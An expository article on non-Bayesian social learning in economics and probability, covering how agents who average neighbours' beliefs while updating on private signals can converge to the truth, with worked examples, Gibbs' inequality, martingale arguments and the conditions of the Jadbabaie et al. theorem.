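# Non-Bayesian social learning from private signals: when beliefs converge to the truth

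## The learning problem and what counts as learning the truth

Social learning theory is the study, within economics and applied probability, of how people form beliefs about an unknown fact from both their own experience and one another. In Bayesian models, each person draws every conclusion that probability theory permits from all she has seen and heard. Non-Bayesian models keep some of that reasoning but replace the part that concerns other people with a simple rule, such as averaging. Such a rule discards information and can count the same information twice, but under fairly mild conditions, people who follow one can all become certain of the truth.

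### States, signals and beliefs

Four acquaintances, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dora, have bought the same model of phone and want to know whether it is a good one. Each week, each of them either has trouble with their own phone or doesn't. They also hear what one or two of the others currently think of the model, but they don't see how anyone else's phone performs.

The *state* is the answer to the question the agents face, here "good" or "bad". The set of possible states, Θ, is finite. θ denotes any state in Θ, and θ* denotes the true state, which never changes. A *private signal* is a random observation that only one agent sees. Agent i's signal in period t is ωᵢₜ. The *likelihood* ℓᵢ(s | θ) is the probability that agent i sees signal s when the state is θ. For example, if a good phone gets through a week without a fault with probability 0.9 and a bad phone with probability 0.6, the likelihood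 of a fault is 0.1 in the good state and 0.4 in the bad one.

Each agent knows her own likelihoods but not necessarily anyone else's, and her signals in different weeks are independent given the state. These definitions mostly follow the setup in *Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012), which also assumes that every signal has positive probability in every state. So even fifty bad weeks can't let Ana rule out a state completely.

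A *belief* μᵢₜ(θ) is the probability that agent i gives to state θ at time t, and her *prior* μᵢ₀ is the belief she holds before her first signal. Bayes' rule for revising a belief is easiest to use in terms of odds, meaning the ratio of the beliefs in two states. When agent i sees signal s, her new odds between states θ and θ̂ are

μᵢₜ₊₁(θ) / μᵢₜ₊₁(θ̂) = [ℓᵢ(s | θ) / ℓᵢ(s | θ̂)] × [μᵢₜ(θ) / μᵢₜ(θ̂)].

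The factor in the first bracket is the *likelihood ratio* of the signal. Suppose Ana starts with even odds, a belief of 0.5 in "good". The first week passes without a fault. This signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so her odds on "good" rise to 1.5 to 1 and her belief to 0.6. In the second week the phone fails. A fault has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so her odds fall to 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 and her belief to about 0.27.

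Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A faultless week adds log 1.5, about 0.41, to Ana's *log-odds*, and a fault subtracts about 1.39, so one fault outweighs three good weeks but not four. The odds form also shows that no evidence can correct a lone Bayesian's prior if it gives the truth odds of zero, because zero stays zero whatever multiplies it. With any other prior, a lone Bayesian reaches the truth as long as her signals distinguish the states. The proof uses Gibbs' inequality (a fact about average log likelihood ratios) and martingales (random sequences whose expected next value is the present one).

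An agent's *neighbours* are the people whose beliefs she can observe, and the *network* is the list of who can observe whom. Links have a direction. In the example, Ben and Carla hear from Dora, Ana hears from Ben and Carla, and Dora hears from Ana. Dora's opinion takes two steps to reach Ana, and Carla's takes three to reach Ben (through Ana and then Dora), but everyone's opinion eventually reaches everyone else. Such a network is *strongly connected*, meaning that a directed path leads from each agent to every other. If Dora stopped listening to Ana, the other three would still hear Dora's news, but nothing they learned could reach her.

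### Why other people's beliefs are hard to use

Suppose that all four begin with even odds that the phone is good. Dora's phone arrives before the others' and develops a fault in its first week, so her odds in favour of "good" fall to 1 to 4, a belief of 0.2. Ben and Carla hear this and, having no other evidence, move to 0.2 as well. A week later Ana hears 0.2 from Ben and 0.2 from Carla. If she treats these as two independent pieces of bad news, she multiplies the odds, gets 1 to 16, and believes that the phone is good with probability 0.06. But only one phone has broken, and the right answer is still 0.2. The error grows if Ana's report then reaches Dora, who may mistake her own news for new evidence.

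DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for such repetition persuasion bias. In their model, this bias makes a person's influence on group opinion depend on her connections as well as her accuracy. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, cite laboratory experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv on networks of only three people. Subjects updated fairly well in some circumstances but were worse at judging repeated observations and indirect information of uncertain origin.

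To avoid the mistake, Ana would have to keep track of the whole history of her neighbours' beliefs, trace each piece of information to its source, and pick out whatever is new. *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018) describes this as the work of a Bayesian in a network. If Ana did not know who talks to whom, she would also have to assign probabilities to the possible networks.

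Averaging works in this case: the average of 0.2 and 0.2 is 0.2, which is correct. But if Ben and Carla had each reached 0.2 because of a fault in their own phone, the correct answer would have been 0.06, and the average would have been much too high. Ana hears the same two numbers in both cases, so no rule that uses only the current numbers can be right in both. A simple rule must get some cases wrong along the way, and the interesting question is whether the errors eventually disappear.

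Three kinds of agent recur in the literature, and they differ in what they do with the reports they hear:

- A Bayesian Ana remembers every report she has heard, works out which private signals could have produced them, and counts Dora's fault once. She can do this only with a full model of the network and of everyone's signals, or with probabilities over the possible models.
- An Ana who follows *DeGroot averaging* starts from one initial opinion and at each step replaces it with a weighted average of her neighbours' current opinions, possibly including her own. No new signal arrives after the start, so the group can only mix the opinions it began with.
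- A non-Bayesian learner with continuing signals also pools her neighbours' current beliefs by a simple rule, but she receives a new private signal every week and handles that signal with Bayes' rule. She treats the current beliefs around her as all there is to know and ignores how they arose, an assumption that Molavi and colleagues call *imperfect recall*.

The last kind of agent applies Bayes' rule to her own signals but a simpler rule to other people's beliefs. Molavi and colleagues defend this split because an agent knows the distribution of her own signals, while a neighbour's belief may combine many pieces of partly redundant information. The split also helps theorists isolate the effect of pooling beliefs, since any failure to learn must come from the pooling if agents process their private signals correctly.

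### Agreement, correct forecasts and learning

*Agreement* means that the difference between any two agents' beliefs, μᵢₜ(θ) − μⱼₜ(θ), tends to 0 for every state θ. The definition does not involve the true state θ*, so agents can agree without having learned the truth.

In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) give an example in which a large population agrees on an action but ignores most of its information. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability 2/3. A "Senate" of one hundred people pools its members' signals optimally and announces which of two states looks more likely. Everyone else follows the verdict because it outweighs a single private signal. The chance that everyone is wrong therefore stays the same however many people are outside the Senate, since their signals never enter into the decision. Mossel and Tamuz prove a stronger result for Bayesian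 agents who agree on exact beliefs rather than only on an action. If their signals are independent given the state, their common belief must equal the one they would hold after sharing every signal. The proof relies on each agent's belief being the correct probability given what she knows, so the guarantee does not extend to agents who average beliefs.

A second standard concerns prediction. An agent's belief implies a *forecast* of her own next signal, namely

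mᵢₜ(s) = Σ ℓᵢ(s | θ) μᵢₜ(θ), with the sum over all states θ,

and the forecast is eventually correct if mᵢₜ(s) tends to the true probability ℓᵢ(s | θ*). With a belief of 0.6 in "good", Ana expects a faultless week with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. If the phone is in fact good, the true figure is 0.9. Four friends who had all settled on 0.6 would agree perfectly and forecast badly.

Jadbabaie and colleagues' main definition of learning requires the agent to eventually forecast any finite run of her future signals correctly, which is stronger than requiring correct forecasts of only the next signal. Suppose the weekly chance of a fault is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the state, and the true chance is 0.5. An agent who gives probability one half to each of the two false states forecasts a fault next week with probability 0.5, which is correct. But she gives two faults in a row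 a probability of (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, when the true value is 0.25.

*Learning* means that an agent's belief in the true state tends to 1: μᵢₜ(θ*) → 1. In this model, an agent who learns also comes to forecast correctly, but she can forecast correctly without learning when two states look the same to her. States are *observationally equivalent* for an agent if her signals have the same distribution under both. Every signal she could see then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her own signals never change her odds between the two states.

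Jadbabaie and colleagues construct a case with two agents and two states in which the agents agree and forecast correctly but never learn which state is true. Each period, each agent privately sees the toss of her own coin. The two coins always match in state θ₁ and always differ in state θ₂. Each coin on its own comes up heads half the time in both states, so the states are observationally equivalent for both agents. Suppose one agent starts with belief 0.8 in θ₁ and the other with 0.4, and each gives equal weight to her own belief and the other's. After one exchange, both beliefs are 0.6, and they stay there because neither agent's tosses provide any evidence about the state. Each agent correctly forecasts heads on her own coin with probability one half, and her forecasts of any longer run of her own tosses are also correct.

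The agents could learn the state by comparing their coins once. But they exchange only beliefs, and a belief that stays at 0.6 whichever way the coin falls reveals nothing about the toss. Even two Bayesians with a common prior would be stuck if they exchanged only their beliefs about the state.

Observational equivalence is much less of an obstacle to learning when different agents confuse different states. Suppose the phone has three possible states: good, weak battery and bad microphone. Ana never makes calls, so she cannot tell "good" from "bad microphone". Ben makes calls all day but keeps his phone on a charger, so he cannot tell "good" from "weak battery". If the phone is good, neither can establish this alone, but Ana can rule out a weak battery and Ben can rule out a bad microphone. Learning results therefore require that no false state be observationally equivalent to θ* for every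 agent at once. The phone example satisfies this condition, unlike the coin example.

Researchers differ in how strictly they define learning. Mossel and Tamuz study agents who receive one signal each and hold opinions between 0 and 1. They say that an agent has learned if her limiting opinion rounds to the true state, so a limit of 0.6 is enough when the true state is 1. This looser standard is reasonable for a finite group with one noisy signal per person, because such a group cannot in general reach certainty. When agents receive new signals every week, certainty in the limit is a realistic standard. Agents may fail to meet it either by staying uncertain forever, as with the coins, or by *mislearning*, which means that their belief in some false state tends to 1.

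### Repeated exchange and one-time action

The four phone owners talk week after week in a fixed network and can revise their beliefs as often as they like. In a different family of models, people act one after another, each only once. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) opens with an example in which a hundred people arrive in turn at two neighbouring restaurants, and each picks one after seeing the choices of those ahead of her and consulting a private signal. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a similar queue, in which each person adopts or rejects some behaviour after a private signal that is either high or low. Although the people in these queues are fully Bayesian, they may still herd on the wrong choice.

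The most important difference is whether people see others' beliefs or only their actions. A belief of 0.51 that the phone is good and a belief of 0.99 lead to the same purchase, so an onlooker who sees only the purchase cannot tell them apart. But Molavi and colleagues point out that seeing actions is as good as seeing beliefs if the range of possible actions is rich enough for each action to reveal the belief behind it. A trader who names a price, for example, reveals more than one who only buys. The source of new evidence also differs. In the queue, each new person brings one signal and then has no further say, while in the network the same people keep collecting signals and talking about what they think. Sadler's *Social Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides from 2018, covers both kinds of model, with sequential actions first and repeated averaging after.

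The averaging model came first. DeGroot (1974) described a process by which the members of a group arrive at a common probability distribution, and worked out which distribution they reach. His theory dealt with consensus, not with whether the consensus is accurate, which Golub and Jackson later studied for large societies whose members each start with one noisy signal. The two herding papers of 1992 brought attention to the sequential setting. In 2012 Jadbabaie and colleagues combined DeGroot's averaging with continuing private signals, and proved that agents in a strongly connected network of fixed size can then learn the truth. Their theorem concerned one way of pooling beliefs. In 2018 Molavi and colleagues started instead from general assumptions about how agents treat their neighbours' beliefs, derived the rules that fit those assumptions, and asked which rules lead to learning, which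 leave agents uncertain and which can make them sure of something false.

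## Why likelihood ratios lead a single agent to the truth

A group that pools beliefs can only spread what its members learn from their own signals, so it helps to begin with one agent who hears from nobody. Suppose Ana has a coin that is either kind A, which lands heads with probability 0.7, or kind B, which lands heads with probability 0.3. She knows these probabilities but not which kind she has. The coin is in fact kind A, and she tosses it repeatedly, each toss independent of the others. If she follows Bayes' rule, she becomes certain of A from any prior that gives A a probability above zero. Some non-Bayesian rules also make her certain of A.

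### Evidence as a running total

Heads has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 in favour of A, and tails has a ratio of 3/7. In natural logarithms, heads therefore adds 0.847 to Ana's log-odds on A, and tails subtracts 0.847. After t tosses with results s₁, …, sₜ, her log-odds are

log[μₜ(A)/μₜ(B)] = log[μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + Σ log[ℓ(sₖ | A)/ℓ(sₖ | B)],

with the sum over k from 1 to t. Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Learning without Recall*, begin their analysis of convergence in networks with this equation for one agent. The prior enters once. After that, each signal adds a term that does not depend on what Ana believes at the time. For this coin the terms are all the same size, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters: twenty-one heads and nine tails, in any order, leave her where twelve heads in a row would.

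Since A is true, 70% of tosses push her up and 30% push her down, and the mean gain per toss is 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339. This is enough to estimate how long a bad prior holds her back. If she starts with a belief of 1% in A, her log-odds are log(1/99) = −4.60. Dividing 4.60 by 0.339 gives 13.6, so on average her log-odds pass zero at about the fourteenth toss. (Her actual log-odds move in whole steps. She needs six more heads than tails to get past even odds, which takes 15 tosses on average.)

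The mean gain is the *relative entropy* of the true state with respect to the false one:

h(θ*, θ) = Σ ℓ(s | θ*) log[ℓ(s | θ*)/ℓ(s | θ)], with the sum over all signals s.

The value of h can depend on which state is true. If a good phone fails in 10% of weeks and a bad one in 40%, the log-odds on the truth grow by an average of 0.226 a week when the phone is good and 0.311 when it is bad. In the coin example, h happens to be 0.339 for either kind of coin.

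### Gibbs' inequality

Signals from the true state favour that state on average, but they need not do so most of the time. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, describe a die that is either fair or loaded. The loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5 and each other face with probability 4/25. If the die is loaded, four throws in five show a face other than five, and each of those throws is evidence that the die is fair. But a five adds 0.182 to the log-odds on "loaded", while any other face subtracts only 0.041, so the mean gain per throw is 0.2 × 0.182 − 0.8 × 0.041, or about 0.004. This gain is positive but so small that someone who starts at 10% on "loaded" would need nearly 600 throws on average to reach even odds.

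*Gibbs' inequality* guarantees that the mean gain is never negative. The proof rests on Jensen's inequality, which for the logarithm means that the average of the logs of some positive numbers is at most the log of their average. The reason is that the curve of the logarithm bends downwards, so a straight line between two points on it lies below the curve. Write p(s) for the probability of signal s in the true state and q(s) for its probability in the false one. Then

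−h = Σ p(s) log[q(s)/p(s)] ≤ log Σ p(s) × [q(s)/p(s)] = log Σ q(s) = log 1 = 0.

Hence h ≥ 0. Because the logarithm has no straight stretches, the two sides are equal only if q(s)/p(s) takes the same value for every signal. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so that value has to be 1, and p and q are the same distribution. In other words, h is zero only when the states are observationally equivalent for the agent. (The proof divides by p(s), which is harmless here because every signal has positive probability in every state.)

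For Ana's coin, q/p is 3/7 for heads and 7/3 for tails. Weighted by the true probabilities, these ratios average 1 and their logarithms average −0.339. Ana learns because the average of the logs is below the log of the average, which is 0. Francetich and Kreps trace the result to I. J. Good, who stated in 1965 that the expected log factor in favour of the truth is positive and credited the result to Turing.

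### From a positive average to certainty

By the strong law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from one distribution tends to the distribution's mean with probability 1. Ana's log-odds are a constant plus the sum of t such draws with mean h, so the log-odds divided by t tend to h. Because h is positive, the log-odds grow without limit and her belief in A tends to 1.

Chance still matters early on. After 10 tosses, the average gain is 3.4 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the probability that Ana has seen more tails than heads is about 5%. After 100 tosses, the average gain is 33.9 and the standard deviation is 7.8. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the standard deviation grows in proportion to the square root of that number, so chance matters less as the tosses accumulate.

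With more than two states, the same calculation applies to the true state paired with each false one. Rahimian and Jadbabaie conclude that a lone Bayesian learns the true state if and only if h is positive for every false state. Philosophers of science use a result of this kind to test whether an inductive logic is any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents a "Likelihood Ratio Convergence Theorem", which establishes that the probabilities of false hypotheses very probably approach 0 as evidence accumulates.

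### The same toss averaged in two ways

Martingales give a second way to prove convergence. They are not needed for one agent with independent signals, since Gibbs' inequality and the law of large numbers are enough to prove convergence. They become useful when agents' beliefs depend on one another and no longer split into a sum of independent terms, as in a network whose members average their beliefs.

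Whether a sequence is a martingale depends on the probabilities used to calculate its expected next value. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, illustrate this with two characters, Alice, who updates by Bayes' rule without knowing the state, and Carroll, who knows the state and tries to predict Alice's belief. They assign different probabilities to the possible values of Alice's future belief.

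Suppose Ana takes Alice's role and, before tossing the coin, thinks it is equally likely to be of either kind. She gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, while an onlooker who knows the coin is of kind A gives it 0.7.

| Quantity | Before the toss | After heads | After tails | Average if A is true | Average by Ana's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
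| Odds of B to A | 1 | 3/7 | 7/3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| Log-odds of A to B | 0 | 0.847 | −0.847 | 0.339 | 0 |

Ana's belief is a martingale under her own forecast, which means that her expected posterior equals her prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives this as a general fact about Bayesian updating. If Ana expected tomorrow's toss to make her more confident in A on average, she would already have reason to be more confident.

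If A is true, the odds of the false state to the true one are a martingale instead. For the coin, the expected likelihood ratio is 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 7/3 = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. In general, the true probabilities cancel the denominators of the likelihood ratios, leaving the sum of the signal probabilities under the false state, which is 1. An appendix to *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) uses the martingale property to show that the likelihood ratio of a false model to the true one has a limit.

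Ana's belief in the truth is then a submartingale: its expected next value is at least its present one. When she sees signal s, she multiplies her belief in θ* by ℓ(s | θ*)/m(s), where m(s) is the probability that she had forecast for s. A line of algebra in the proofs of Jadbabaie and colleagues shows that the average of this factor under the truth is

1 + Σ [ℓ(s | θ*) − m(s)]²/m(s).

The sum adds squares divided by positive numbers, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if her forecast is already right. In the example it is 0.2²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 0.16, which raises her expected belief from 0.5 to 0.58. The expected rise depends heavily on her starting belief. For symmetric signals of this type, a formula in *Decentralized Bayesian learning in dynamic games* (2016) gives an expected rise of 0.0074 from a belief of 0.01 and less than 0.0001 from a belief of 0.99.

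An agent's belief in the truth can rise on average even when her next observation will probably lower it. Suppose Francetich and Kreps's die is loaded and the agent initially assigns probability 0.1 to "loaded". Her first throw lowers her belief to 0.0964 with probability 0.8, but her average belief after the throw is 0.1006.

Even when the average belief in the truth rises, the average belief in a false state can rise too. This cannot happen with two states, because the two beliefs add up to 1, but it can with three or more, as Hart and Rinott (2022) point out in a second paper with the main title *Posterior Probabilities*. Suppose that the coin might land heads with probability 0.7, 0.6 or 0.1, that Ana gives each possibility one third, and that 0.7 is correct. After one toss, her average belief in 0.7 rises to 0.41, but her average belief in 0.6 also rises, to 0.375, because her average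 belief in 0.1 falls. Hart and Rinott show that the average belief in a false state can even rise and fall many times before it finally declines toward zero. The log-odds of 0.7 over 0.6, by contrast, grow from the first toss by 0.022 per toss on average, and this growth eventually drives her belief in 0.6 toward zero.

### What martingale convergence adds, and what it leaves open

By the *martingale convergence theorem*, a martingale that is bounded below, or a submartingale that is bounded above, converges to a finite limit with probability 1.

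To see why, suppose someone trades on Ana's belief. A ticket pays 1 if the coin is of kind A, and its price is always Ana's current belief. The trader buys a ticket whenever the price drops below 0.4 and sells it once the price rises above 0.6. Each completed round earns at least 0.2, and an unsold ticket can lose at most 0.4. By Ana's forecast, the price is a martingale, so no trading strategy can have a positive expected profit. The expected number of completed rounds is therefore at most 0.4/0.2 = 2. If the price had any chance of swinging between the two levels forever, that number would be infinite. The same argument works for any other pair of levels, so the price has to settle somewhere.

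The theorem does not identify the limit. If both kinds of coin landed heads half the time, every likelihood ratio would be 1 and Ana's belief would converge immediately to her prior. Proving that the limit is the truth requires using the difference between the two states. Under A, the odds of B to A converge to some finite number. Each toss multiplies these odds by 3/7 or 7/3, so they cannot settle at any positive number and must converge to zero. Gibbs' inequality leads to the same conclusion and also gives the speed of convergence, since the odds shrink by a factor of e^−0.339, or 0.71, in a typical toss.

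The likelihood ratio tends to zero even though its average is 1 at every date. Increasingly rare but increasingly large values keep the average at 1. If Ana starts from even odds, then after ten tosses her odds favour B in under 5% of cases, but those cases account for 85% of the average.

The martingale property also limits the probability that misleading signals will drive Ana's belief in the truth very low. The odds of B to A start at 1 and have an average of 1, so the probability that they ever reach 99, which would put her belief in A at 1%, is at most 1/99. For this coin, the odds would reach 99 only if she had seen six more tails than heads at some point, which has a probability of exactly (3/7)⁶, or about 0.6%. Francetich and Kreps derive a looser limit, 15% in this case, from the fact that the logarithm of her belief in the truth is also a submartingale. They assume that the agent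 knows the correct probabilities, but not that the signals are independent or identically distributed over time. The bound of 1/99 does not require independence either.

### What the prior changes

Ana's prior contributes a fixed term to a sum that grows without limit, so any positive prior eventually stops mattering. Even a small prior causes only a modest delay, because it enters the sum as a logarithm. She needs about 14 tosses on average to offset a prior of 1%, and about 41 to offset a prior of one in a million. Each further tenfold reduction in the prior adds just under seven tosses (2.30/0.339).

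The prior nevertheless remains in the odds. Suppose Ana starts with a 1% belief in A and Ben with 50%, and they watch the same thirty tosses, with 21 heads and 9 tails. Ben's odds on A are then about 26,000 to 1 and Ana's about 263 to 1. His odds were 99 times hers at the start, and they will still be 99 times hers after a million tosses. But their beliefs are now 0.99996 and 0.996, and the difference between them goes to zero as the tosses continue.

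No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. If A and B are the only possibilities, an agent who starts with zero belief in A is certain of B and still forecasts heads with probability 0.3 after a thousand tosses with 700 heads. A lone agent cannot correct this, but one who averages beliefs with others can pick up a positive belief in A from a neighbour.

The same gap appears in Doob's theorem of 1949, the classic result on Bayesian convergence. Miller (2018) gives a full proof in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. Martingale convergence shows that the agent's beliefs tend to those she would hold if she had seen the whole infinite sequence of signals. If different states produce different signal distributions, that sequence reveals the state, because each signal's long-run frequency equals its probability by the law of large numbers. But this conclusion is guaranteed only for a set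 of states to which the agent's own prior gives probability 1. Critics objected that the theorem still applies to an agent who puts all her prior on one state, even though her beliefs will be wrong if any other state is true. Miller grants that the theorem is not much use with a badly chosen prior, but replies that with a well-chosen one the guarantee covers a very large set of states. The criticism is stronger when the unknown quantity has infinitely many dimensions, because the set of exceptions can then be large even for a prior that looks sensible.

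With finitely many states, the difficulty arises only when the true state has zero prior probability. Ana's overall probability for any event is the average of its probabilities under A and under B, weighted by her prior. Suppose that her prior on A is 1% and that, when A is true, she has a 10% chance of never converging to it. Her overall probability of failure would then be at least 0.1%, but by Doob's theorem it is zero. So any event to which she assigns probability 1 overall also has probability 1 under each state that she has not ruled out.

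### Raising every likelihood ratio to a power

Ana need not be a Bayesian for any of this to work. Suppose that she misjudges the strength of evidence in a regular way and raises each likelihood ratio to a fixed power α > 0 before she multiplies her odds by it:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)^α × old odds.

With α = 2, she treats each toss as if she had seen it twice, while with α = ½, two heads shift her belief only as far as one head should. Grether's 1980 model puts one exponent on the likelihood ratio and another on the prior odds, and this rule is the special case in which the second exponent is 1. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) lists Grether's model among the non-Bayesian rules that researchers often observe.

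Taking logarithms turns the power α into a multiplier. Ana's log-odds are now her prior log-odds plus α times the same sum as before, so they grow by αh per signal on average. Since α is positive, αh has the same sign as h, so her beliefs still converge to the truth by the law of large numbers, but at a different speed.

| Power α | Step per toss | Mean gain per toss | Tosses to offset a 1% prior | Average factor on the odds of B to A |
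|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.424 | 0.169 | 27.1 | 0.92 |
| 1 (Bayes) | 0.847 | 0.339 | 13.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.695 | 0.678 | 6.8 | 1.76 |

The table shows that the larger the power, the sooner Ana overcomes a bad prior, but noise grows by the same factor as the gain. After a single tail from even odds, her belief in A falls to 0.16 if α = 2, compared with 0.3 for a Bayesian. In this example, when she starts from even odds, the sign of her log-odds is the same for every α, so overreaction makes her more confident, whether she is right or wrong, but no more likely than a Bayesian to favour the right state.

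Her confidence is also incoherent. Suppose her belief in A is 0.9. Heads would move it to 0.98 and tails to 0.62. She gives heads a probability of 0.66, so she should expect her belief after the next toss to average 0.86. A Bayesian with a belief of 0.9 always expects it to average 0.9 after the next toss. Even if A is true and heads has probability 0.7, the overreacting Ana's belief falls on average, to 0.87. Her belief therefore isn't a martingale under her own forecast or a submartingale under the truth, but it still tends to 1.

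The last column of the table shows where the martingale proof stops working. For a power α between 0 and 1, the odds of the false state to the true one fall on average, and the convergence theorem still applies to them. For α above 1, their average grows without limit, by 76% per toss when α = 2, while the odds themselves go to zero. The argument from the law of large numbers still works because it uses the logarithms of the odds.

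Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure*, study a close relative of this rule, in which an agent applies Bayes' rule with the wrong likelihoods. In their example, the more common signal has probability 0.8 in the true state. A cautious agent believes this signal has probability 0.6 in the true state and 0.4 in the false one, while an overconfident agent believes the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the correct figures are 0.8 and 0.2, the cautious agent in effect raises every likelihood ratio to the power 0.29, and the overconfident agent to the power 1.58. The mean gain is positive for both, at 0.243 for the cautious agent and 1.318 for the overconfident one, compared with 0.832 for an agent with the correct figures. But the overconfident agent's expected false-to-true odds grow by 89% per signal.

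Liu and colleagues prove that a lone cautious agent learns the truth with probability 1. For the overconfident agent they prove only convergence in probability, which means that at any given late date she is very likely to be nearly certain of the truth. She could still return to doubt infinitely often, at ever rarer intervals. The strong law of large numbers rules this out because her signals are independent and identically distributed, so she too learns with probability 1. Statisticians have met a similar obstacle: *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes Doob's martingale method as difficult to extend to posteriors that depart from Bayes' rule. Departures other than fixed powers can also lead a lone agent to the truth. For example, a different conservative rule in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) does so when the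 agent's model is correct.

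## Averaging neighbours' beliefs while private signals keep arriving

A lone agent's log-odds are a running total of her evidence. This is no longer true when she averages beliefs with her neighbours, because each new belief mixes her evidence with their beliefs, which already contain some of hers. In 2012, Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that everyone in such a group can still become certain of the truth, even if the most influential members are the worst informed.

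### The rule

In each period, agent i first applies Bayes' rule to her own last belief, using her new private signal. She then averages the result with the beliefs that her neighbours held at the end of the last period:

μᵢₜ₊₁(θ) = aᵢᵢ μᵢₜ(θ) ℓᵢ(ωᵢₜ₊₁ | θ)/mᵢₜ(ωᵢₜ₊₁) + Σ aᵢⱼ μⱼₜ(θ), with the sum over her neighbours j.

The denominator mᵢₜ is the probability she had forecast for the signal. The number aᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to neighbour j, and aᵢᵢ, her *self-reliance*, is the weight she gives to her own Bayesian update. Her weights add to 1 and don't change over time. If her self-reliance is 1, she is a lone Bayesian. If nobody's signals carry information, the rule reduces to DeGroot averaging. The weights need not reflect anyone's accuracy, and she doesn't have to remember who told her what, since only the weighted average of her neighbours' beliefs enters the formula.

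In other models, the steps come in a different order. Agents in the 2018 model of Molavi and colleagues pool beliefs first and then apply Bayes' rule. In *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs* (Salami, Ying and Sayed, 2016), each agent averages her neighbours' beliefs after they have updated on their current signals, so news reaches her one period sooner.

As an example of the 2012 rule, suppose Ana tosses the coin from the previous section, which lands heads with probability 0.7 if it is of kind A and 0.3 if it is of kind B. The coin is of kind A. Ben's signals have the same distribution for both kinds of coin, so he can learn only from Ana. Ana gives weight 0.5 to her own update and 0.5 to Ben. Ben gives 0.75 to himself and 0.25 to Ana. Both start with a belief of 0.5 in A, and the first three tosses are heads, heads and tails.

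| Toss | Ana's Bayesian update | Ana's new belief in A | Ben's new belief in A | A lone Bayesian with Ana's signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Heads | 0.778 | 0.639 | 0.525 | 0.845 |
| Tails | 0.431 | 0.478 | 0.553 | 0.700 |

For example, the second toss raises Ana's own belief from 0.6 to 0.778, and averaging this with Ben's 0.5 gives 0.639. Ben averages his 0.5 with Ana's earlier 0.6 and gets 0.525.

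After three tosses, Ana leans slightly towards the wrong state, although she has seen two heads and one tail. Averaging with Ben has diluted the effect of the heads on her belief, but not yet that of the tail, which came last. Ben, who has no evidence of his own, leans towards the right state because he is still reacting to what Ana believed before the tail. The order of the signals matters here, as it never does for a Bayesian. If the tail had come first, Ana would have ended at 0.609 and Ben at 0.495.

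### The theorem and its four conditions

Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every agent's belief in the true state tends to 1 if four conditions hold:

- (a) The network is strongly connected.
- (b) Every agent has positive self-reliance.
- (c) At least one agent has a positive prior on the true state.
- (d) No false state is observationally equivalent to the true state for every agent.

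Condition (a) ensures that each agent's evidence can reach every other agent. Condition (b) ensures that evidence enters the group at all, because if all self-reliances were zero, the agents would keep averaging their priors and ignore every signal. Without condition (c), every agent's belief in the truth would start at zero and stay there, since neither Bayes' rule nor averaging can produce a positive belief from zeros. Condition (d) ensures that the agents' signals together are enough to identify the truth.

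The theorem holds however unequal the weights are, and it does not require well-informed agents to be influential. Signals must be independent over time, but different agents' signals in the same period may be correlated. If all agents have the same signal distributions, condition (d) implies that each could have learned the truth alone, so sharing beliefs does not help them in the long run.

### How one positive prior spreads

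An averager who starts with a belief of zero in the truth begins to give it some probability as soon as one of her neighbours thinks it possible. In the example of the four phone owners, Ana hears from Ben and Carla, Dora hears from Ana, and Ben and Carla hear from Dora. Suppose the phone is good but only Carla thinks this possible, with a prior of 1%. Everyone has a self-reliance of 0.5 and divides the remaining weight equally among their neighbours.

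After one week, Ana's belief in "good" is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. After two weeks, Dora's is half of that, 0.00125, and after three weeks, Ben's is half of Dora's, 0.000625. These numbers do not depend on anyone's phone, because Bayes' rule leaves a belief of zero at zero whatever the signal. From then on, all four have a positive belief that their signals can change. Jadbabaie and colleagues call this a "contagion" of beliefs, and in a strongly connected network of n agents it takes at most n periods to reach everyone.

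*Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity* (Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri, 2020) gives a lower bound on the belief that spreads in this way. The bound is the original prior multiplied by the weight with which it has reached the agent in T periods and by n(l₀/n)ᵀ, where l₀ is the smallest probability of any signal in any state. For Ben after three weeks, the bound is about four in a hundred million, far below his actual belief of 0.000625. It is this low because it has to hold even for the least favourable signals, and the proof needs only that it is positive.

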